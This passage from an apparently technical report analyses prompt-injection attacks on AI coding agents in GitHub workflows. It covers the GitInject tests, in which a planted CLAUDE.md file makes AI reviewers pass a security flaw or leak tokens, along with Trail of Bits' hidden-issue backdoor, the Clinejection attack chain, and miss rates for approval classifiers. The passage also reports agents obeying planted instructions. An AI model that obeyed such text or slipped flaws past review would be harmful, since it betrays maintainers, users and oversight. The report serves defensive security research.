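A program outside the model can enforce the part of the rule about direct writes. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions, on a benchmark of simulated tasks. With a small open model, the average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time, though the researchers tested only one template for such attacks. Progent could stop an agent from pushing to the default branch. But an agent that fixes bugs needs permission to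 edit source files, and it could use that permission to plant a flaw.

### Tests on live workflows

*GitInject* tested whether AI reviewers can resist this kind of influence. Its tool creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, submits an attack, checks what happened and deletes the repository. The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The workflows followed the published examples, except for a changed trigger in Google's, and ran without prior approval.

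The researchers compared their results from real workflows with those of three simulators on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of the attacks worked on GitHub. The best simulator missed ten of them and the other two missed all fourteen, because simulators leave out details such as where a runner stores its token.

Of the 23 pairings in which an attack applied to a workflow, 15 succeeded against at least one model. Attempts to steal credentials succeeded in five of ten pairings, while attempts to manipulate a reviewer's judgment succeeded in five of six. The remaining attacks looked for private repositories or ran up the project's bill.

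The most informative test ran Claude's reviewer on the same pull request with and without an attack. The pull request added a module to protect a website against forged requests, but the module compared secret tokens in a way that could reveal them through small differences in timing. Without the attack, the reviewer found the flaw. The researchers then told the reviewer, in a CLAUDE.md file added to the pull request, that a separate team handled this kind of code. This attack needed no credential or command, and the reviewer now described the token comparison as appropriate and reported only problems unrelated to security.

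When the researchers put an equivalent instruction in the pull request's description, Claude's reviewer still caught the flaw. The results differed because the harness loads CLAUDE.md as standing instructions from the project. It therefore gave a stranger's file the same level under the integrity rule as a maintainer's, although no one had endorsed it. A real maintainer might well write such a file, so the model could not reliably recognise the forgery.

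The result did not depend on the exact wording. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, all ten paraphrases of the instruction file worked, and all ten paraphrases in the description failed. The instruction file also worked in all five runs on each of GitHub, GitLab and Hugging Face. The description worked in one of five runs on Hugging Face.

The researchers tried two instruction-file attacks on each of nine models, one to steal a token and one to hide a flaw. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both. The other seven complied with both, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Google model in the test. When the instruction was in the description, only GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash let the flaw pass. Maintainers have good reason to use a model that resisted, but two attacks per model are too few to show that the problem is disappearing.

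In one attack on a release, a failing test printed planted instructions into the build log, and an agent that repaired failed builds followed them. It moved the project's version tag to a commit that nobody had reviewed. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. It failed from an outsider's fork for a reason unrelated to the model. GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks for, so the workflow never started.

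### What the countermeasures cost

The researchers then measured defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four of these target the reviewer's judgment, four target credentials, and one uses an enormous description to make the review more expensive. They also ran five benign reviews to see how each defence affected them.

| Countermeasure | Leg it cuts | Benign reviews completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Judgment attacks that still worked (of 4) |
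|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Keep GitHub's token out of the working copy | Part of [B] | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | Part of [C], and some routes to secrets | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | Part of [C] | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | Part of [A] | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | Most of [A] | 4 | 0 | 0 |
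| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | Parts of all three | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Those three measures and the author filter | Most of [A], parts of [B] and [C] | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Protecting the token is an easy choice because it blocks three attacks and has no drawbacks. But neither protecting credentials nor restricting tools stops any of the four judgment attacks. Only measures that cut untrusted input do, as expected from the integrity rule.

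Taking away the agent's power to merge doesn't restore its judgment either. The agent still posts a review that misses the flaw, and a maintainer may believe it. But the maintainer has a chance to catch the flaw before it is merged, which matters a great deal if they read the code themselves.

The author filter stops all nine attacks but also blocks one of the five benign reviews. That one-in-five rate depends heavily on which reviews the researchers chose, because the filter refuses to review outsiders' pull requests. A library that receives most of its contributions from outsiders would lose most of the agent's reviews. The filter's success against the attacks also depends on the researchers' choices, since all nine attacks came from outsiders. It would not stop a malicious instruction file that a maintainer had already merged.

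For projects that want automatic review of outsiders' work, *GitInject* recommends combining the token, tool and Markdown measures. This combination does not block the billing attack or one judgment attack, which uses the pull request's description. Six of the nine models resisted that judgment attack without any countermeasure, so a project using one of them with the recommended measures would have faced only the billing attack in this test.

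Removing Markdown files also hides legitimate documentation from the reviewer. Attackers may also get around it, because Google's agent can load commands from another file format and Anthropic's agent supports custom tools written as code. The researchers did not test either route. As a more general fix, the harness could ignore every instruction file on an outsider's branch, but the list of such files grows as providers add features.

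All these numbers come from small samples. The researchers ran each attack five times, and five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, while five successes are compatible with one as low as 57%. Each benign review accounts for a fifth of the usefulness score, so the table can't show whether one defence reduces usefulness slightly more than another. The researchers told the providers about the attacks before publishing, so some of the results may have changed since.

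### Backdoors written from feature requests

In the August 2025 demonstration by Trail of Bits, the attacker needed Copilot itself to write the bad code. The target was a small web application that the firm had built for the test. An issue asked for Spanish and French translations and contained further instructions in markup that GitHub did not display. A maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot would have seen only a reasonable request.

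Copilot added the translations. It also fetched and ran the attacker's script, which changed the project's lock file. A lock file is a long list of the exact packages a project uses and where to download them. The changed entry pointed to a tampered copy of a legitimate package. Trail of Bits chose this file because programmers rarely review changes to it. Once somebody merged the pull request and deployed the application, the attacker could run commands on its server.

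Copilot's firewall was active, but it allowed the connection to the attacker's script because the script was on GitHub. No private data left the agent's environment. Copilot could not merge its own work, but a person missed the attack twice, when assigning the issue and when merging the patch. The issue page hid the instructions, and the malicious line in the patch was visible but in a file that few people read.

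The firm demonstrated this attack on its own repository and gave no success rate. *Copilot or Coconspirator*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan), describes another attack, which got Copilot to add a flaw to a project's build pipeline that an outsider could then trigger. The attacker only had to file a feature request that a maintainer would assign to Copilot. The maintainer could not have found the malicious text at the time of assignment, even by retrieving the issue's source.

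### The unauthorised Cline package

In February 2026 somebody published a corrupted, unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline. The incident also involved a stolen credential. Most accounts trace the incident to an agent that sorted issues.

Cline's maintainers had added that agent in December 2025. Khan found a way to get from a stranger's issue to Cline's publishing credentials, and described it as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*:

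1. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title went straight into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent could run commands, so planted text could make it install and run a stranger's program.
3. That program could replace files in a build cache that all the repository's workflows shared.
4. The nightly release job loaded its dependencies from the cache and held the publishing tokens, so the altered files could run there and send the tokens out.

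Khan tested the planted instructions on a copy of the repository, and the agent followed them every time. He reported the problem on 1 January and got no useful reply. After he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. But according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), someone deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which users install Cline's command-line tool. On 17 February an unknown person used the token that still worked to publish a new version of the tool.

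It isn't certain that this person obtained the token through the issue-sorting agent. Khan presumes so, because he had noticed failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February that looked like traces of a tampered cache. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes this route only as reported. The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong, but nobody has published a record of the original issue or of the token leaving the release job.

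The effect on users was mild. The unauthorised version, which was available for about eight hours, differed from the previous one only by an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, rates the severity as low. Cline reported no evidence that the incident had exposed users' data. Whoever published the package could have made it install something much worse.

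The theft and the corruption need separate remedies. Stealing the token was exfiltration, and revoking the right token on 9 February would have prevented the bad release. The harm to users was a failure of integrity, because their computers installed software that Cline had not approved. Revoking the token afterwards did not help people who had already installed the package.

Protecting the token would not have been enough. An attacker who controlled the cached dependencies could have altered the nightly build directly, and the release job would have published it with its own valid credentials. Cline also stopped using the shared cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials, which closes this route too.

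The security company StepSecurity noticed that the unauthorised version of Cline lacked the cryptographic attestation that links legitimate packages to their source and build pipeline. Checking for that attestation would have caught an attacker who published from outside the pipeline, but probably not a build poisoned through the cache, because that build would have come from the real pipeline.

### What each rule misses

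Willison's trifecta covers only data theft, so someone relying on it could miss attacks like the one in the paired reviewer test or the Trail of Bits backdoor. The trifecta does apply to the token theft at Cline, but only if one considers the issue-sorting job and the release job together.

The Rule of Two does better, since it requires supervision for an agent that reads strangers' issues and pushes directly to the default branch. But the maintainers can satisfy the rule by making the agent work in a sealed sandbox and leave its patch in a file. The agent then has only [A], exposure to untrusted input. Meta's rule covers a single session, and nothing important has changed by the end of it. The harm comes later, when somebody else merges the bad patch and users run it.

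The issue-sorting agent at Cline shows how hard it can be to count the properties correctly. Its GitHub token could only read the repository and write to issues, so the agent appeared to have no access to a sensitive system beyond the key for its own model. But the shared cache let it influence releases, which wasn't apparent from its listed permissions. The release job needed no language model, so a rule about agents would not have covered it.

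The Rule of Two gives a maintainer no reason to review a patch more carefully when the agent that wrote it had only [A], or [A] and [C]. This is true even though Meta offered the rule as a minimum and a maintainer's merge can fairly be called a form of supervision.

Under the integrity rule, removing [B] or [C] limits the damage an agent can do during its session but doesn't raise the integrity level of its patch, which depends only on what the agent read. Developers can raise that level by removing untrusted input. If the job requires reading a stranger's report, the project's safety depends on who endorses the patch and how carefully they check it.

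## Role splits that developers have adopted

A role split divides a coding job among agents, phases or ordinary programs so that no single one holds all three legs of the trifecta. In the simplest version, an agent reads a stranger's issue but cannot act, and a separate program acts on its conclusion. The argument that every useful coding agent is unsafe depends on one session doing the whole job, which a role split avoids. Several widely used coding agents now have some kind of split built in.

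### What may pass between roles

A split is safe only if the role that reads untrusted text cannot pass instructions to a more powerful role. Otherwise an attacker can take over the first role and have it write a message that takes over the second. The attacker can then use all three legs, even though neither role has all of them.

Counting the possible messages is a good way to check this. If a role has to pick one of N fixed messages, it can pass on at most

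log₂ N

bits of information. Suppose the small library's issue sorter must return one of eight labels, and an ordinary program rejects any other reply. An attacker who completely controls the sorter gets log₂ 8 = 3 bits. That is enough to mislabel an issue, but not to tell the next agent to install a package. A 500-character summary has room for about 3,300 bits, counting 95 possible characters at each position, and an instruction fits easily.

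| What the first role passes on | The most it can convey | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight fixed labels | 3 bits | Choose the wrong label |
| Any combination of the eight labels | 8 bits | Choose several wrong labels |
| The number of one of 1,024 issues | 10 bits | Point the next role at the wrong issue |
| A 500-character summary | About 3,300 bits | Give the next agent a full instruction |
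| A patch | Whatever the size limit allows | Instruct the next agent, or supply code for the next program to run |

Someone other than the model has to set the list of labels. If the sorter can invent labels or add a sentence explaining its choice, it has a free-text channel again.

A short message can still do damage if the next role takes a drastic action in response. If the maintainers have configured one of the eight labels to start an agent or merge a pull request, an attacker only needs to get that label applied. The three-bit limit restricts the attacker to outcomes the maintainers set up, so the maintainers have to make sure that any of the eight would be acceptable on any issue.

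A ten-bit issue number is too short to hold an instruction, but if the next agent opens the issue, it reads everything a stranger wrote there. Wang and colleagues advise developers to put only the issue's number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions, but they still enter the context window when the agent fetches them, so the agent still has [A].

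### Splits that fail at the hand-off

Many projects already separate the model from the program that acts on its answer, but some trust the answer too much. Wang and colleagues call an attack "Agentic Workflow Injection" when a stranger's text enters a model's prompt and then influences what a GitHub workflow does. The text can steer an agent that has its own tools, or it can shape an answer that a later script acts on.

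The main example is the issue-labelling workflow adapted from OpenAI's Codex repository, in which an ordinary script applies the agent's labels. The script doesn't check them against a list of permitted labels, so a stranger who influences the agent also influences what the script does with its permission to edit issues. OpenAI acknowledged the report. The harm is probably small unless a label triggers another action, and checking the labels against a fixed list would have limited it further.

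In Google's official example for its Gemini CLI agent, the agent sorted a batch of issues and returned a list of issue numbers with labels for each. The script checked the labels but not whether the issue numbers belonged to the batch, so text in one issue could change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request. More than 100 other workflows had adopted this example or something close to it before Google corrected it.

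The worst of these cases was one of GitHub's own workflow templates. It asked a model to summarise each new issue in a paragraph, then posted the summary as a comment. The model had no tools, but the script pasted its summary into a shell command, so a summary with the right punctuation could end the comment early, and the runner would execute the rest. The runner also held a token that could write to issues. GitHub corrected the template in February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that the researchers' detection tool flagged still used the old version.

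The tool flagged 519 of 13,392 workflows. Wang and colleagues read all the flagged workflows and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of the collection. Nobody had previously reported 343 of these. In 419 of the 496, the stranger's influence passed through the model's answer into a later script. In 103, it steered an agent directly, and 26 had both problems. The researchers confirmed these cases by inspection, so some of the attacks might fail on a live repository.

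The 419 are good evidence that taking away a model's tools achieves little if the next program trusts its output. They don't show that splitting a job is more dangerous than giving everything to one agent, because 393 of the 496 workflows used a GitHub component that sends a prompt to a model and returns text. A model without tools can do little harm except through whatever reads its answer, so nearly all the failures in those workflows were bound to occur there.

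Few of the ready-made components help developers with any of this. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 "actions" (packaged steps that people add to their workflows) from GitHub's AI-assisted category and their own searches. About 29% did not use a language model. 371 of the actions make a model's output available to later steps, but only 21 let a developer restrict who can start them. Among the ten most widely used, only the main Claude and Codex actions had this control.

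Restricting who may start an agent stops a stranger from triggering the hand-off, though it isn't a role split. Before accounting for such controls, the researchers found 881 workflows in which a stranger's text could reach something sensitive. An effective control blocked the stranger in 362 of them. In 335 of these the control came with the action, while in only 56 had the workflow's developers written one themselves, and some workflows had both. Most developers evidently rely on the protection that comes with the product, so a split is likely to be common only if it is the default.

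### GitHub's staged writes

GitHub's Agentic Workflows have an elaborate split by default. The agent's requests to write anything wait in a file until other jobs have checked them, an arrangement GitHub calls "safe outputs". GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the sequence:

1. An activation job checks whether the person who triggered the workflow may do so. It also cleans the text of the triggering issue or comment, for example by removing links to unlisted sites and disabling HTML tags.
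2. The agent works with read-only permissions. When it wants to post a comment, it calls a tool that records the request in the file.
3. After the agent finishes, a detection job gives the file, any patch and the workflow's original prompt to a second model. This model looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy, and its verdict decides whether the workflow continues.
4. Separate jobs carry out the approved requests, each with the permissions for its own task. The job that posts comments can write to issues but not to code.

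Fixed rules also limit what the agent can request. A workflow's author chooses the permitted kinds of write and can cap their number, for instance at three pull requests per run. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) puts the central requirement formally. For every workflow,

permissions(agent job) ∩ {write permissions} = ∅

which means that the two sets have nothing in common. An attacker who takes over the agent gets no token that can push code, and can't get one from the later jobs, because the agent's job has ended before they start.

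The delay could make the agent less useful, since it can't see the result of its own writes. For example, if it requests a new issue and then needs to mention that issue in a comment, the issue doesn't have a number yet. The specification lets the agent use a placeholder name, which the later job replaces with the real number. According to the specification, GitHub didn't require a person to approve each write because approval gates create bottlenecks, "defeating automation's purpose".

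This split only partly removes [C]. The later jobs run automatically, so a permitted comment is published without anyone approving it. How much an attacker can do depends on the kind of output. If the author permits only labels from a fixed list, the result is close to the three-bit example. A comment is free text, and in GitLost the agent published a private README through this kind of permitted comment. A pull request can carry any code, but a person normally has to merge it. GitHub acknowledges that an agent working within the limits may still produce content that looks legitimate but doesn't fit the context.

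The detection job doesn't remove a leg of the trifecta either. It is a form of supervision, because it relies on a model to judge text that a stranger may have influenced. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the job runs by default, and the workflow stops if it doesn't finish. A workflow author can turn the job off or replace the model with ordinary scanning programs.

The notes an agent saves for its next run are another hand-off, and developers may easily overlook it. An agent that has read a stranger's issue could leave a note that a more trusted agent later loads. To prevent this, GitHub keeps a separate branch of saved notes for each integrity level. Only runs at a given level can write to that level's branch, so an agent that has read a stranger's issue can't add to the notes of agents that read only merged code.

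### Codex's two phases

OpenAI's Codex cloud service splits a task into a setup phase and a later agent phase, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of May 2026. The setup phase has access to the internet and to any secrets the developer has configured. The service removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

The setup phase has secrets and a way to send them out, but it runs the developer's script without a model that planted text could mislead. A hostile package may still run its own code during installation, while the secrets are present. The agent phase may read a stranger's issue, but it has neither the secrets nor a connection. This leaves the agent with little more than [A] and a patch for someone to review, plus [B] if the repository is private.

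The prepared working environment carries over from setup to the agent's phase. Setup comes before any model has read untrusted text, so the danger is that a secret will carry over too, not that someone has planted instructions. If the setup script writes a password into a configuration file, the agent can still read it there after the official copy is gone.

Some developers want secrets to remain available while the agent works. One described needing this for API keys in *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The options included storing the keys as ordinary environment variables, which remain available, or having the setup script copy them into the agent's environment. The developer recognised that these were equivalent. Either would undo the split, at least for those keys. A reply recommended putting each authenticated service behind a tool,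 so that ordinary code handles the key and the model never sees it.

Enabling internet access weakens the other half of the split. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks Codex to fix a reported bug. The bug report includes an instruction to run a script, supposedly to reproduce the problem, and the script sends the repository's latest commit message to a stranger's server. With the default setting, the script could still run but would have no internet connection to send the message. OpenAI advises developers who enable access to permit only the domains they need and to review Codex's output and work log.

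### Claude Code's proxy

Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code separates the agent from the credentials it uses. The agent runs in a virtual machine with a copy of the repository. When the agent runs a Git command, the machine authenticates to an external proxy with a limited credential that Anthropic created for this purpose. Anthropic says the proxy verifies this credential and checks the operation, including whether a push is going to the configured branch, before it attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

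A hijacked agent can't reveal the real token because it doesn't have it, and the proxy also limits what the agent can do with that token. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, requests to GitHub's API reach only the repositories attached to the session. A GitLost-style attack could still succeed if a developer attached both a public and a private repository, because the proxy would then carry out requests to either.

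Anthropic extended this protection to other credentials during 2026. In July it had no secure store for them and warned users against putting keys in environment variables, which any command the agent ran could read. By late November, Anthropic kept these keys outside the virtual machine and added them to matching requests after the requests left the machine. A coding agent can therefore call a service that needs a key without holding the key, though it can still misuse the service.

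The default setting, "Trusted", limits network access to package registries, GitHub and other listed domains. Developers can turn network access off, but connections to Anthropic's API still work, and Anthropic warns that data may leave that way. Connected MCP tools also bypass the domain list, because their traffic travels through Anthropic's servers.

This split protects credentials, but it doesn't by itself fully remove a leg. A session that works on private code and reads a stranger's bug report has [A] and [B]. With "Trusted" network access, it may also be able to send data out. Turning off the network and disconnecting outside tools would bring it close to [A] and [B] alone, provided that only insiders can see the branch it pushes.

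The optional auto-fix feature brings more untrusted text into such sessions. Anthropic says Claude can watch a pull request, respond to failed tests and reviewers' comments, and push a fix when the right change seems clear. On a public repository, strangers can also comment on pull requests. Claude may use the user's own GitHub account to post replies, which are labeled as coming from Claude Code. Anthropic warns that these replies could trigger other automation, including programs that deploy infrastructure when somebody comments.

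Those replies could also defeat a filter that another agent depends on. If Claude repeats part of a stranger's comment in a reply from a maintainer's account, GitHub's integrity filtering could rate the stranger's words as "approved". A person reading the thread would see the note saying that Claude wrote the reply, but the note wouldn't affect a filter that checks only the account.

### Copilot's branch and the human merge

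A person has to merge the changes that GitHub's Copilot cloud agent makes. Microsoft says the agent can only create and push to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", and that the repository's usual branch protections still apply.

Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* describes an agent that prepares changes and leaves the user to decide whether to create a pull request, while GitHub's *Application card* describes an agent that can open pull requests itself. For a public repository, this difference has little effect on the risk of leaks, since anyone can read a branch once the agent has pushed it. In both descriptions, the default branch stays unchanged until a person acts.

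The project's automated tests are in effect another role in the split. They execute the patch they receive from the agent, and they may hold secrets or a token with write access, which would give them [B] and [C]. GitHub therefore treats Copilot like an outside contributor. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button to approve the run. GitHub advises that person to look especially carefully at any changes to the workflow files.

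This protection slows the agent down because the tests don't run until someone approves them. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators skip the approval. It was still off by default in August and September. GitHub warns that turning it on may allow unreviewed code to gain write access to the repository or read its secrets. An administrator who wants faster tests can avoid most of that risk by first limiting the test workflows to a read-only token and no secrets.

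GitHub also restricts who can approve the finished work. If a repository requires approval before a merge, the person who asked Copilot for the change can't give it. This stops a developer from getting around a two-person rule by having an agent write the code. It should also help against planted instructions, because the person who assigned a misleading issue has already missed the problem once. The small library may have trouble following this rule if it has only one active maintainer.

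The branch limit doesn't remove [B]. GitHub lets maintainers give Copilot secrets to use during its tasks, and Copilot might write anything it can read in a session to its branch. A person doesn't always choose the task, either, because GitHub also offers automations that start the agent on a schedule or in response to events in the repository. If an outsider can cause the event, no maintainer looks at the request before Copilot does, though the project still reviews the changes before merging them.

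### Separate agents for sorting and fixing

Projects can also split sorting and fixing between different agents. The library's sorter would read every issue, but it would have no private data and could apply only preset labels. The fixer would have a working copy of the code and push to its own branch. Planted text that fooled the sorter could then only change a label, and the fixer wouldn't see most issues that strangers file.

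Copilot fits this arrangement because a maintainer normally decides which sorted issues it works on. If strangers file 1,000 issues a year and a maintainer assigns 100 of them, the fixer reads 100 issues instead of 1,000.

But when the fixer starts on one of those 100 issues, it usually reads the stranger's original text, which is still in the repository even though the sorter passed on only a label. This split reduces how often the fixer encounters an attack but does not remove [A]. To remove [A], the project has to withhold the original issue from the fixer and give it something else to work from.

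The sorter could fill in a form with fixed answers. Suppose it can choose from 12 parts of the library, 20 released versions and 6 kinds of failure. That makes 1,440 possible reports, or about 10.5 bits. One might be "the file parser crashes in version 2.3", and a capable fixer could write tests for the parser until it found a crash on an empty file. An attacker could waste the fixer's time with a false report, but couldn't tell it which package to install.

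The form would often leave out information the fixer needs. If a crash happens only with one unusual file, a fixer without that file may never reproduce it. Feature requests also rarely fit a list of options. The form is reasonable for routine bugs in a project with good tests, and maintainers could rewrite the reports that don't fit it.

### Which splits come as defaults

The four products change different parts of the agent's access, and a developer can undo some of the protection in each with a setting.

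| Product | What the agent lacks by default | What can weaken the split | Defaults as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Agentic Workflows | Write permissions and credentials | Permitting free-text comments; adding a token that reads private repositories | June 2026 |
| OpenAI's Codex cloud | Setup secrets and internet access | Enabling internet access; storing keys as ordinary environment variables | May 2026 |
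| Claude Code on the web | GitHub credentials, pushes to other branches and most of the internet | Choosing full network access; attaching private and public repositories together | November 2026 |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | Merging, pushes to other people's branches and running the project's workflows | Turning off workflow approval; supplying secrets | September 2026 |

None of these defaults limits an agent to two of Meta's properties on every repository. Codex comes closest, because it removes secrets and network access while the agent works. Whether the others do so depends more on which repository the agent can read and who can see its output.

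Other splits exist mainly as advice to developers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a coding agent that fixes a parser bug in a private repository. The agent may open a draft pull request but not merge it, and separate policies stop it from adding unapproved packages or disabling security tests. The guide recommends asking what is the most serious thing an agent can complete before someone else has to make an independent decision, which for this agent is a bad proposal. Copilot already works much like this, but a company that builds its own agent has to set up the limits itself.

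OpenAI similarly advises developers who build agents on its platform to use a credential broker, a program outside the agent's environment that adds secrets to approved requests. Anthropic's cloud service already does this for its users. Wang and colleagues propose that makers of AI actions replace free-form answers with restricted ones, such as a checked set of labels, where the task allows. They say the Claude and Codex actions have adopted such measures, but developers can still leave them unused, as the labelling workflow from OpenAI's own repository shows.

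### How many projects use a split

Coding agents are common in GitHub workflows. *GitInject* reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that mention the Claude action, 2,200 that mention the Codex action and 1,600 that mention the Gemini action. Some of these files may belong to abandoned projects or to workflows that never run.

Wang and colleagues had found far fewer earlier in the year, with 5,212 workflows using Claude's main action, 492 using Codex's and 244 using Gemini's. Use may well have grown quickly, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable enough to measure the growth. Wang and colleagues excluded copies of repositories and looked for files that run the action, while the later search counted any mention.

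Nobody appears to have published a count of workflows that use a role split. The nearest figure comes from *GH-AWTrace*, which collected about 25,000 Agentic Workflows. GitHub's compiler separates the agent from the jobs that write unless the workflow's author overrides it, so staged writes would be fairly common. But the collection doesn't show how many of these workflows are still active, or how many restrict the agent's output tightly enough to stop an instruction from passing through.

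Companies have adopted Agentic Workflows too. When GitHub opened the product for public preview, it quoted the online car dealer Carvana, which was using agents for changes across several repositories, and the retailer Marks & Spencer, which had built a catalogue of workflows for its teams to reuse. These examples are evidence that some large companies find the product useful with its restrictions, but GitHub chose them for an announcement, so they don't show how many do.

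The roughly 34,000 mentions of the Claude, Codex and Gemini actions are harder to interpret. An action runs inside a workflow, and the project's developers choose that workflow's permissions and later steps, so a complete split usually exists only if they build one. It seems unlikely that most have, since so few add even a control on who may start the agent.

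## Supervision instead of a dropped leg

The Rule of Two lets an agent keep all three properties if a person or another reliable check supervises it. For a coding agent, the person is usually a developer answering permission prompts, and the other check is increasingly a second model. If either were dependable, one agent could safely read strangers' issues, look up customers' reports and push code. The argument that every useful coding agent is unsafe would also lose its fourth premise, that no model reliably refuses injected instructions.

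Anthropic has published the most data on this, in support of its decision to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans, which took effect in August 2026. In this mode, a model instead of the user decides whether a risky action may go ahead. By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although runs started from a script still began in manual mode.

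### People approving single commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do push back on larger decisions, though many of those rejections were presumably about design rather than safety.

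To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

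Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them caught, and the rest follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers were a poor backup for the checker. Requiring both a tester and the checker to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had refused these as often as they refused other dangerous commands.

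The setting probably made people look worse than they are. The testers weren't risking their own files or credentials, and a command that would wreck a maintainer's repository does little harm in a throwaway one. A maintainer with a publishing token on the machine would probably take more care. The commands were also "clearly dangerous". An attacker would try to make one look routine, which might lower the checker's score more than the testers'. So the study doesn't show how often maintainers or auto mode would stop a real attack. It is still good evidence that people click through prompts, because a gap of 800 to six is too large for the setting to explain easily.

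The decline within sessions is more convincing, because every tester worked in the same environment. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Boredom with a paid task may have contributed to the decline, but developers also get bored at work.

People did better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The published figures imply that the share of overreach blocked was roughly 60% in the group that approved each action, 54% in the group that relied on an automated reviewer, and 40% in the group that wrote standing rules in advance. The gap between the first two is too small to show that people did better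 than the automated reviewer, but both are far above 13.6%. Participants answered at most 18 prompts, which described actions in everyday terms instead of showing shell commands.

A reviewer often can't judge a command from the command alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving a routine setup script also approves whatever code is inside it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may be outside the action itself. For example, posting a comment on a public issue is normal unless the agent is quoting a customer's report it read 20 steps earlier.

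Referring more actions to a person doesn't solve this. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and argues that a guard that refers 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that refers five.

### What the automated checker sees

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the process:

1. A probe scans tool output, such as files and web pages, before the agent reads it. If something looks like a planted instruction, the probe adds a warning.
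2. The agent may read files, and edit those inside the project, without further checks.
3. A separate model, the classifier, examines most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or any tool output.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness hands over to the user, or ends the run if nobody is there.

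Hiding tool output from the classifier is a sensible precaution because it keeps text planted in a file from influencing the classifier directly. But it works only if the stranger's text arrives as tool output. Some workflows, including the one behind the Cline incident, copied an issue's title straight into the agent's prompt, where the classifier would presumably treat it as the user's own words.

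The exemption for edits matters more for integrity. Anthropic leaves those edits for people to review through version control. A flaw planted in a source file is an ordinary edit, so auto mode doesn't check it. Auto mode can stop an agent from uploading a token, but it doesn't provide the endorsement that a patch needs before a merge.

Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders only those.

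| Outcome | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass makes the agent much less annoying to use, but it lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

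In return, developers get an agent that can work for hours without stopping to ask. Among Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers, users who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests. But the comparison wasn't randomized, and those who switched may already have been using Claude more heavily. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the extra work was worthwhile.

### No successes in 720 attempts

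Dangerous commands can come from an agent's own mistakes. To test planted text specifically, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a similar automatic reviewer, failed in 42 of 720 runs (5.83%).

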